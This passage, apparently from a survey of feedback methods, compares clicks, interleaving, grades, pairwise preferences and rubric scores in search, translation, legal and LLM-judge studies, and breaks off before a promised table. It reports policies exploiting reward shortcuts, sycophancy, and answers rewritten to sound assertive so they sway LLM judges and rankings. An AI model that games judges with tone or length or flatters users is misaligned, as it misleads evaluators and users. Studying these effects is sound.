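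Some students saw the results in reverse order, with the best at the bottom. They looked further down the page but clicked on worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average rank in the judges' order was 3.27, compared with 2.67 for students who saw the normal or swapped pages. A click therefore partly reflects how good the alternatives were and isn't an absolute measure of a page's quality.

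Joachims and colleagues proposed treating clicks as comparisons instead. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and fifth results on a page. Since people mostly read from top to bottom, the user probably saw the second result and skipped it before clicking the third. This gives three preferences: the third result over the second, the fifth over the second, and the fifth over the fourth. The click on the first result gives none, because it may reflect only trust in the ranking.

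The preferences inferred from clicks matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first experiment, fairly close to the 89.5% rate at which the judges agreed with each other. On the reversed pages, the inferred preferences matched 83.0% of the time, which suggests that the rule works well even when the ranking is bad.

Another rule initially appeared even more accurate, matching the judges 84.1% of the time. It treated a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it. But Google had already put the better result first in most such pairs, so the rule would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked the top result blindly. When the results appeared in reverse order, the rule's accuracy fell to 70.0%. Developers who tested it only on normal pages would have overestimated how much they could learn from the clicks.

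The first rule has a different weakness. It only produces preferences for lower results over higher ones, so a learner could satisfy all of them by reversing the ranking. To prevent this, developers need other evidence that the existing order is often right, or need to vary the order themselves.

### Interleaving two rankings

A search company can run an A/B test to find out which of two ranking algorithms is better. It shows half its users results from one algorithm and the rest results from the other, then compares the clicks. *Interleaving* instead mixes the two rankings into a single list. One common version is called team draft.

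1. The user types a query, and each algorithm produces its own ranking.
2. A coin toss decides which algorithm picks first. It puts its top result on the page.
3. The other algorithm adds its highest result that isn't already there. The two repeat this, with a new coin toss for each round, until the page is full.
4. The user sees an ordinary page of results and clicks as usual.
5. Each click counts for the algorithm that added the result. The algorithm with more clicks wins that query, and the company compares wins over many queries.

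Suppose algorithm A ranks four pages P, Q, R, S and algorithm B ranks Q, T, P, U. A wins the first coin toss and adds P to the combined list, then B adds Q. B wins the next toss and adds T, then A adds R. The user sees P, Q, T, R. If the user clicks Q and T, B wins by two clicks to none. A user who always clicks the top result favours neither algorithm in the long run, because each is equally likely to fill that position.

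Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims compared absolute measures with interleaving in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), using the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. They deliberately made some rankings worse, for instance by shuffling the top results, so they knew in advance which rankings were better. With the amount of data they had, interleaving reliably identified the better ranking, but none of the eight absolute measures they tried did. Those measures included the number of clicks per query, how often users rephrased their query and how often they left without clicking.

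Absolute measures are hard to interpret because the same behaviour can have opposite causes. A user may click once because the first page answered the question, or because nothing else looked worth opening. Users also differ in how readily they click, and some queries attract more clicks than others. Interleaving shows the same person results from both algorithms for the same query, which cancels these differences much as a pairwise comparison cancels a rater's leniency. In *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), Greg Linden, who had worked on Amazon's early recommender, highlights the researchers' main explanation that expressing a relative preference is easier for searchers.

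This experiment is unusually useful for separating the effect of what judges see from the effect of what they record. Users clicked on results in both the A/B test and the interleaved test, and for them only the page differed. The analysis also changed, from counting clicks to crediting them to the competing systems, but users didn't have to learn a new scale or answer a new question. The result is therefore good evidence that seeing the alternatives together can itself make feedback more sensitive.

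Interleaving still needs many users. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, found that detecting very small differences took about 50,000 interleaved page views, which were about as reliable as assessors' judgments of the results for 5,000 queries. For a busy search engine, the page views are far cheaper than the judgments.

Interleaving corrects for position but not for other shortcuts. If one algorithm favours pages with sensational titles, its results will attract more clicks wherever the coin toss puts them. The experiment would then produce a precise but misleading estimate of how much users prefer that algorithm.

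### Trained assessors comparing web pages

Search companies also pay people to judge results. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) tested whether these assessors do better with grades or preferences. Six experienced assessors employed by Microsoft judged pages for 51 queries, about 12 per query. They either graded a single page as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect, or saw two pages and said which was better. In the preference task, they could mark a page as bad but could not declare a tie. Both tasks used the same guidelines on relevance, trustworthiness and ease of use.

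Two assessors gave a page the same grade only about 43% of the time. They agreed fairly well on bad pages and excellent ones, but poorly on those in between. When one assessor called a page Good, the other was more likely to call it Fair (35%) than Good (29%).

To compare the formats fairly, Carterette and colleagues converted the grades into preferences and decided ties by a coin toss.

| | Direct preferences | Grades converted to preferences |
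|---|---|---|
| Chance that a second assessor agrees which page is better | 75–77% | 66–67% |
| Median time per judgment | 2.9 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

Part of the difference comes from the coin toss, which makes assessors agree on only half of the tied pairs. If they could agree on about 70% of those pairs, direct preferences would still do better than grades, but above 80% grades would do better. The advantage of comparing pages therefore depends on how well people can distinguish between pages they would give the same grade.

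The times are also hard to compare directly, because the preferred page stayed on the screen after each comparison and a new one appeared beside it, so assessors often had only one page left to read. But even when a page was new to them, they took a median of 3.9 seconds to state a preference, which suggests that choosing a grade takes time in itself.

Comparing every possible pair would still have been slow. Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, which would take about five minutes at the median speed, while grading all fifteen takes about 95 seconds. But assessors who preferred one page to a second and the second to a third also preferred the first to the third more than 99% of the time, so a sorting procedure can skip most pairs. Pages marked as bad also need no further comparison. Together, these steps cut the number of judgments to about 40, which would take just under two minutes. Preferences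 would then take only slightly longer to collect than grades, and assessors agree more on preferences.

Carterette and colleagues also let assessors say that they "definitely" preferred a page. This option did not reliably measure the strength of a preference, because when one assessor used it, the other usually recorded an ordinary preference for the same page. Developers who ask annotators whether an AI answer is "much better" or "slightly better" should check how consistently the annotators use those terms.

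These findings contrast with Benton and Gallacher's, whose experienced essay markers gained nothing from comparing. Carterette and colleagues' assessors were experienced too, so experience alone can't explain the difference. The search grades may have been vaguer than the essay mark scheme, as assessors' disagreement over Fair and Good suggests. Another difference is that Benton and Gallacher checked the scores against pupils' other work, whereas Carterette and colleagues measured agreement between assessors, who could agree because they shared a preference for, say, tidy pages.

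### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how well this serves users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). For each participant, they compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with the most recent posts from accounts the participant followed, and asked the participant about the posts.

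The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and participants reported that these made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. People react to posts that anger them, so an algorithm that counts reactions as approval will find more such posts, with anger serving as a shortcut.

Netflix distrusted stated ratings because they didn't match what people watched. Milli and colleagues later drew almost the opposite lesson, finding that people's behaviour didn't match what they said they wanted. Both can be right, since ratings may reflect what people admire, while clicks may reflect impulses they would rather not have. A developer has to decide which of these the system should serve before choosing a format to measure it.

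Asking people what they prefer does not remove every shortcut. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the share of angry and hostile posts fell, but the ranking may also have favoured posts that agreed with users' existing views, which is close to sycophancy. A chatbot trained on what users say they like could likewise be less provocative than one trained to keep them talking, but still tell them what they want to hear.

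### From search results to long AI answers

Several of these precautions also apply to AI feedback. Developers can randomise which answer appears first, hide predicted scores from judges, ask some judges the same question twice, and choose the sample of answers themselves. They can also make two answers deliberately different in quality, as Radlinski and colleagues did with rankings, and check which feedback format detects the difference.

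The figures on speed and accuracy transfer less well. Carterette and colleagues' assessors could compare two web pages in about three seconds because they only had to see whether each was relevant. A judge needs minutes to read two long answers and may need longer to check their claims.

Interleaving has no close equivalent for written answers. A search engine can mix links from two algorithms into one list that still makes sense, but a text that alternated paragraphs from two chatbots would be incoherent, especially if they disagreed. Users would instead have to read two complete answers to compare them, which would double their effort and make them aware of the test.

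Searchers can also often tell whether a result was useful. Someone looking for a bus company's route map can see whether the map is there when they open the page. The user who asks for antibiotics for the flu can't check the answer so easily.

A search engine can only reorder existing pages. Website owners write pages to exploit its ranking, but they take time to learn what works, and the search company can demote those pages. A policy writes its own answers and trains directly on the reward, so it can learn a shortcut much faster.

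## Experiments in which people judge the same AI output in two formats

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the answer people prefer in a pair also gets the higher score when people rate each answer alone. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot far weaker than current models. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 13 people rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw pairs of the same answers and picked the better one or marked them equal. Four people judged each of 1,000 answers and each of the 500 pairs.

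For each pair, Bansal and colleagues pooled three people's judgments in each format. The table shows the percentage of all pairs that received each combination of verdicts.

| | Choosers preferred the first answer | Choosers called them equal | Choosers preferred the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer rated higher | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Equal ratings | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Second answer rated higher | 6.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

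The two formats produced the same result for 40.6% of pairs, hence the paper's headline figure of about 60% disagreement. Most of that disagreement is mild, since in 45.0% of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

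Rounding may also have created some of the ties. When the researchers measured agreement among raters, they averaged three people's scores and rounded to a whole number, and they may have done the same here.

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the table pools three people on each side, which removes some noise, while the 62.7% figure compares one person with three. Changing the format therefore probably added some disagreement, but much less than 60% suggests.

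The average gap in ratings was smaller when the two formats produced opposite winners (1.28 points) than when they produced the same winner (1.58 points).

### What raters and choosers noticed

According to the paper's abstract, ratings and choices disagree because people rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones when choosing. The paper's main worked example suggests the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was short and plain, while the other told a longer story and then gave away the solution. Two of the three choosers picked the longer answer, and one of them called the short one "kind of boring". The raters gave the short answer 4, 4 and 5, and the long one 2, 1 and 2, mainly because the long one broke the instructions.

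In this case the choosers rewarded density and the raters penalised it. One example can't establish a general rule in either direction, but it suggests the difference may arise because raters check an answer against the instructions, while choosers look for whatever distinguishes the two answers.

The study found no bias towards length in either format. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers rated 7 averaged only three words more than those rated 2. The researchers capped answers at 128 tokens, so length had little room to vary, and they caution that people may prefer longer answers in other settings.

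### Each format favours models trained on it

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5 for both because there was too little human data. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points the selection added to Alpaca's win rate.

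| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each format favoured the reward model trained on the same kind of label. But with 553 instructions, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance, so the human data show the effect clearly only for choices.

The pattern was more even when GPT-3.5 judged the results of a smaller pair of reward models. When GPT-3.5 rated the results, the ratings-trained model won 47.7% of the time and the choice-trained model 42.0%. When it chose between them, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs and trained both models with the same loss, so the loss function was not the cause. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so any quirk in how it rates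 or chooses would have affected both the training and the test. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may likewise overestimate the improvement.

### How often people repeat a choice

To measure how much disagreement a new format causes, researchers need to know how often people change their judgments when the format stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

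The judges preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). If each choice matched a stable preference 80% of the time and errors were independent, two choices would agree 68% of the time. The repeat rate was 73.9% when the first judgment was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better", but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs for their main tests.

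The 68% is close to the 66% agreement between formats in Bansal and colleagues' data. The two studies used different people, questions and scoring rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, attributing all disagreement between formats to the formats themselves would be a mistake.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when the answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific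 and accurate".

The result doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. Wu's classification of the written justifications gives a more mixed picture.

| What the justification was based on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| Content of the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

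About a third of the justifications still described the answer the participant had actually picked. Other participants may have noticed something odd without reporting it. The experiment also tests memory, because the justification page showed only one answer, while many annotation tools keep both on screen.

Wu did not include a rating condition, so the experiment can't show whether choices are less stable than scores. In a matching test, researchers would tell people who gave an answer a 3 that they had given it a 6, then ask them to explain the score. The experiment still suggests caution about critiques that annotators write after choosing, because a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for the choice.

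### What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how inconsistent labels affect training by randomly flipping some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, before training reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Random errors should largely cancel in a dataset this large, and they did by the usual test, accuracy on unseen pairs. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

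Other measures worsened sooner. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it for the larger one. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. It probably rose because noise makes subtle signs of quality harder to learn, while length remains easy to detect. The judges' bias towards length did not grow, since random flips don't favour long answers.

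Flipping half the labels removes all information about which answer is better, but the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39, a different measure from the earlier figures). This tendency must have come from the model or the training procedure. Best-of-N selection with this reward model did no better than picking answers at random, as scored by a model trained on the original labels, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as N increased.

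Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. This matters because people are probably least consistent on close pairs. But Wu flipped all of these close pairs, and an inconsistent judge would still get many of them right, so the test exaggerates the likely effect of ordinary inconsistency. The secret swaps did not themselves corrupt any labels, because they happened after participants had recorded their choices.

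### Changing only what judges see, or only what they record

Bansal and colleagues had people score both answers from 1 to 7 on one screen, to try to separate the effect of seeing two answers together from the effect of recording a choice instead of a score. These scores ordered the answers differently from separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons, and choices differed from separate scores at almost the same rate. This would suggest that seeing a second answer matters more than switching from a score to a choice. However, they did not report how often two sets of separate scores would disagree with each other, so the 58% is hard to interpret.

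A study of machine translation has a better design because it varies what judges see separately from what they record. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three formats. In the first, the translators saw one translation at a time and marked each error and its type and severity. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they again saw two translations but recorded only which was better or much better, or that the two were about the same.

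The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats. The table shows how much they agreed on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Format | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Ties, Chinese to English | Ties, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked separately | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
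| Errors marked side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Choice between two | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Agreement was low in every format, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. It was highest when translators marked errors side by side, so seeing both translations and having to record each error both helped them agree. Translators agreed hardly more when they simply chose between two translations than when they marked errors in each one separately, but the choices were about a third cheaper to collect.

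Averaged over the two language pairs, the translators' verdicts in two formats matched 63.5% of the time when only what they saw changed, 62.8% when only what they recorded changed, and 55.4% when both changed. For these translators, the two changes affected the verdict by about the same amount. Some of the mismatch would also occur if they judged twice in the same format, which the study did not test.

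The number of ties depends on how finely each format measures quality. In Bansal and colleagues' data, ratings on a 7-point scale produced more ties than choices did. In the translation study, marking errors in each translation separately produced the fewest ties, because a single small error is enough to separate two scores. Some of those score differences were probably accidental, because when two translations contained the same error, a translator working on them separately often marked it in only one. For Chinese to English, translators marked shared errors in the same place 27% of the time when they worked on the translations separately and 68% when they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%.

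Seeing the translations together may not explain all of this gain, because consistency also improved, by about half as much, between translations that had not appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that practice with comparisons sharpened the translators' standards. But the separate judgments were made in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so general experience or a change in working habits could also have contributed.

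Side-by-side viewing also helped translators find errors. They marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, and a check of 50 passages from one system showed that many of these had gone unmarked in the separate format.

### Why translation evaluators keep changing format

Machine translation researchers have switched between these formats over the past two decades, often at WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. In WMT's first human evaluation, in 2006, judges scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning survived. According to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), these scores were vaguely defined, with a 3 for meaning described only as "much meaning".

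In 2007 WMT moved to relative ranking, in which evaluators ordered five translations of the same text, because it gave better agreement. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that evaluators agreed more with each other and with their own earlier judgments when they ranked than when they used Likert scales.

The number of pairs to compare grew too quickly as more systems entered, so WMT adopted *direct assessment*, in which evaluators see one translation and move a slider from 0 to 100. This method had replaced ranking by 2017. To correct for leniency, organisers standardised each person's scores, and they discarded the scores of people who failed quality checks, as *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes. The change from ranking made little difference to the overall results, since the system scores from the two methods correlated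 above 0.9, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020).

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) returned to ranking because evaluators could then see all three translations of a sentence together, along with the sentences before and after it. The aim was for evaluators to read a document's sentences in order instead of at random.

As translation systems improved, direct assessment began to fail for a different reason. Song and colleagues report that it mistakenly scored high-quality human translations below machine output. Untrained evaluators giving a general impression could no longer detect important differences. In 2021 WMT introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the error-marking scheme that Song and colleagues later tested. Professional translators mark each error, and a formula converts the marked errors into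 a score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) gives the usual weights as 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

Translators using MQM also disagree about where an error begins, what type it is and how serious it is. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reported a kappa of about 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is higher than Song and colleagues' figures, but it measures agreement on which errors a sentence contains, not on which of two similar translations is better.

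*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) reports that WMT's general competition used direct assessment with described points on the scale in 2022 and 2023. The competition switched to *error span annotation* (ESA) in 2024. Evaluators using ESA mark errors and their severity without classifying the errors, then score the translation from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first gives them specific evidence for the score. The 2025 evaluation used ESA for 14 language pairs, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the field's de facto gold standards.

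The latest work again shows evaluators several translations together, as ranking did, but keeps the detailed error marking that replaced ranking. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) applies this marking to several translations at once, and *Pearmut* (2026) lists WMT's 2026 findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

### Lawyers who compared and scored legal work

Legal documents are longer than translated passages, and experts may disagree about what makes them good. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI-written work on 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. Each lawyer judged the work for a given task in only one of two formats. They either scored three documents using a rubric that legal experts had written for that task,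 or compared the same three documents in pairs, with no ties allowed.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. They then checked how often the lawyers' judgments in each format matched the intended order.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
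| Share of individual pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row pools everyone's judgments on a task before checking the order, which makes the lawyers look more accurate than they were individually. If 17 people judge a pair independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The second row better describes a single judgment. Comparisons beat chance by 17 points and rubric scores by 4.

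The rubrics may have failed because their criteria covered the wrong things or were too coarse. On any single criterion, a better and a worse document received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Adding judges can't solve this problem, because they would all use the same criteria. A different rubric might have done much better, so the result doesn't show that rubrics fail in general.

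Length is a more serious complication, because the higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A judge who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. The timings make it plausible that the lawyers relied partly on length. In half the pairs, the documents differed by about 600 words or more. Reading 600 words at 300 words a minute takes two minutes, which is longer than the median comparison. Each document appeared in two comparisons, which would have saved some reading, but the lawyers must still have skimmed.

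To measure the effect of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent document but replaced the weaker one, which had been shorter, with a new version that was longer than the excellent document by the same amount. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs, and they preferred it in 43.7% after the replacement.

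The researchers split the original advantage into a part L, associated with length, and a part Q, due to everything else:

- before the reversal, 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal, 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the two versions differ only in length. The second assumption is doubtful. A model that has to write twice as many words may add padding, which would make the new version worse and mean that the lawyers' bias towards length was stronger than the estimate. But it may also add useful analysis. Longer legal documents are often better because they cover more exceptions, so some of the 66% may reflect a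 real improvement rather than a shortcut.

The reversal test used only comparisons, so it doesn't directly show whether rubric scoring would have resisted length better, but the original data offer a clue. The better document was almost always the longer one, and lawyers favoured it about 67% of the time in comparisons but only about 54% of the time in rubric scores, so length had little influence on the rubric scores. With length balanced, the model predicts that lawyers would prefer the excellent document in 57.0% of comparisons, not far above the 54.2% for uncorrected rubric scores. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that much of the advantage of comparisons could disappear if the documents were equally long.

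The advantage of comparisons was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience. They preferred the intended winner in 55.7% of comparisons, while lawyers with four to seven years' experience did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or had a different idea of quality from the one in the researchers' instructions. There were only seven of them, so this needs a larger test.

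### Confident answers and missed errors

Tone can also influence judges who score answers side by side. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowd workers two answers at a time and asked them to score each from 1 to 5. They chose this hybrid format because earlier research had found that people agreed most when they saw several outputs together and scored each one. A separate group checked the same answers for specific errors, such as false statements, repetition or irrelevant material.

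Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while false statements and misreporting what was in the request had much less effect. One reason may be that false statements take longer to check than refusals. Agreement among the people marking errors was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect.

Asking about each error separately did not make the judgments independent. In some pairs, the researchers included an answer written for a different request. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither factuality nor self-contradiction depends on what the user asked. This resembles the halo effect in older rating studies.

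Hosking and colleagues then instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the workers. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves. Workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially when the answer sounded authoritative and less often when it sounded cautious. Workers also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. These figures leave out refusals, which were much more common among the cautious answers.

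In the flu example, workers like these would tend to overlook the mistake in the confident answer B and suspect one in the hesitant but correct answer C. To avoid this, they would need the facts or time to look them up. Adding a line for accuracy to the rubric would not be enough, because the workers in this study were already asked directly about accuracy.

Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may naturally sound more confident. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the tone and compared the workers' error marks with their own.

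The study did not have people score answers separately or simply choose between two, so it can't show which format is most vulnerable to a confident tone. A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups and use the same confident and hesitant answers in each. People in the first group would score one answer, those in the second would score two side by side, and those in the third would choose between two.

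## Tests that add an irrelevant feature to an answer

Good answers often sound confident, so researchers isolate the effect of tone by rewriting an answer in a different tone with the same content and checking whether the verdict changes. In the flu example, they could make the hesitant answer C sound confident while keeping every fact. If C then beats an answer it had lost to, the change in tone caused the new verdict.

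Most of these tests use LLM judges, which can read thousands of altered answers cheaply. The results apply directly when a developer uses an LLM judge to label training data, but they apply to human judges only by analogy.

### Changed verdicts in pairs and in separate scores

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested three features: an assertive tone, elaborate wording, and a very polite and supportive manner, which the paper calls sycophancy. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or slightly more. They either compared two answers, shown in both orders and with a tie option, or scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The two formats therefore differed in both what the judges were shown and what they recorded.

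The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots. For each pair of answers, the researchers noted which one the judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to add one feature, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the preference flipped, averaged over the four judges.

| Added feature | Pairwise comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
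| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate wording | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Polite, supportive manner | 34.9% | 9.7% |

All four judges showed the same pattern, and the larger ones were not consistently harder to sway.

The three features had almost identical effects, which suggests that the rewriting itself may have caused some of the flips. OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrote the answers, was much more capable than several of the chatbots that had written them, so it may have made some clumsy answers clearer. Its instructions for the assertive version also included making the answers compelling. The study had no control group of answers rewritten without an added feature, which would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone.

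A second, more controlled dataset contained 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Software can check these rules, and the researchers told the judges to consider nothing else, so two answers that followed all the rules should have tied. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave tied scores to 85 to 93% of such pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time and tended to favour the altered answer.

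Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a weak chatbot could climb a ranking by changing its tone. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess, then made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. The three rose sharply when the ranking came from pairwise verdicts, and much less when it came from separate scores. But the bottom three in the ranking from separate scores included GPT-4, which most rankings at the time placed first among these six, so this ranking's stability doesn't show that it was accurate. Public leaderboards that count human votes may behave differently.

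### Robustness or insensitivity

A format that often produces ties will produce few flips. Suppose a judge scores a correct answer 6 and a flattering one 5, and rewriting the flattering answer to sound more assertive raises its score to 6. The result is a tie, which doesn't count as a flip. A pairwise judge influenced just as much by the rewrite might switch from one answer to the other. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but its scores would be useless.

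It is unclear how much ties contribute to the low flip rate of 9%. Tripathi and colleagues computed each score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Two different texts would almost never get the same average, so they presumably rounded the scores before counting ties. They do not say whether they also rounded before counting flips. If they didn't, ties explain little of the low flip rate.

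A test without tempting irrelevant features shows the problems ties can cause. For *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 long conversations in which a user mentions preferences or requirements. In one, the user insists on an online college programme but later says that a hybrid one would be fine. Each conversation ends with two possible answers that match in style, completeness and factual accuracy. One uses the earlier information properly, and the other contains a deliberate error, such as still insisting on online programmes. Five LLM judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and also compared the two directly.

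| | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer ahead | 63.0% | 89.0% |
| Tie | 35.9% | Not an option |
| Faulty answer ahead | 1.1% | 11.0% |

When the separate scores differed, they favoured the right answer about 98% of the time, but they were often tied. With ties settled by coin toss, separate scoring would have picked the right answer in 81% of pairs, still 8 points below pairwise comparison.

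The pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders and chose the same answer both times in 90.5% of cases. If the other 9.5% are counted as ties, to make the two formats easier to compare, pairwise judging was right on about 84% of pairs and wrong on about 6%. It detected many more of the real differences than separate scoring did, but it also ranked the faulty answer higher about six times as often.

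A judge can prefer one answer even when it gives both the same score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had LLM judges score answers separately from 1 to 9, and compared each judge's most likely score with its probability-weighted average. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and a small Llama model's tied on 35%. The weighted averages favoured the right answer on about 70% of these tied pairs. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

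As in the earlier flattery example, tied scores could hide a slight preference for an assertive tone that a reward model trained on many such scores could still learn.

Wang and colleagues also had judges score two answers side by side. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o was about as accurate when scoring answers side by side (86.8%) as when choosing between them (85.9%), and less accurate when scoring them separately (83.2%), so seeing the second answer seems to have helped. On RewardBench, side-by-side scoring was no more accurate than separate scoring, and choosing was 2 to 3 points more accurate than both. Neither test added irrelevant features, so the results can't show whether seeing both answers or choosing instead of scoring made Tripathi and colleagues' pairwise judges easier to sway.

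Another of Tripathi and colleagues' tests suggests that insensitivity is not the whole explanation. They took answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, made only these answers more assertive, and compared each with an answer that followed every rule. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules. Separate scoring identified the better answer about as often as before, which a judge that gave both answers the same score every time could not have done. However, formatting rules are unusually easy to check one at a time, and a judge can do so without seeing a second answer.

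### Attractive answers that ignore the instruction

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), compared the formats on 319 pairs of answers from the LLMBar dataset. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but was designed to look better. The study used ordinary answers from MT-Bench for comparison. It also tested a combined method, in which the judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and chooses. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human labels.

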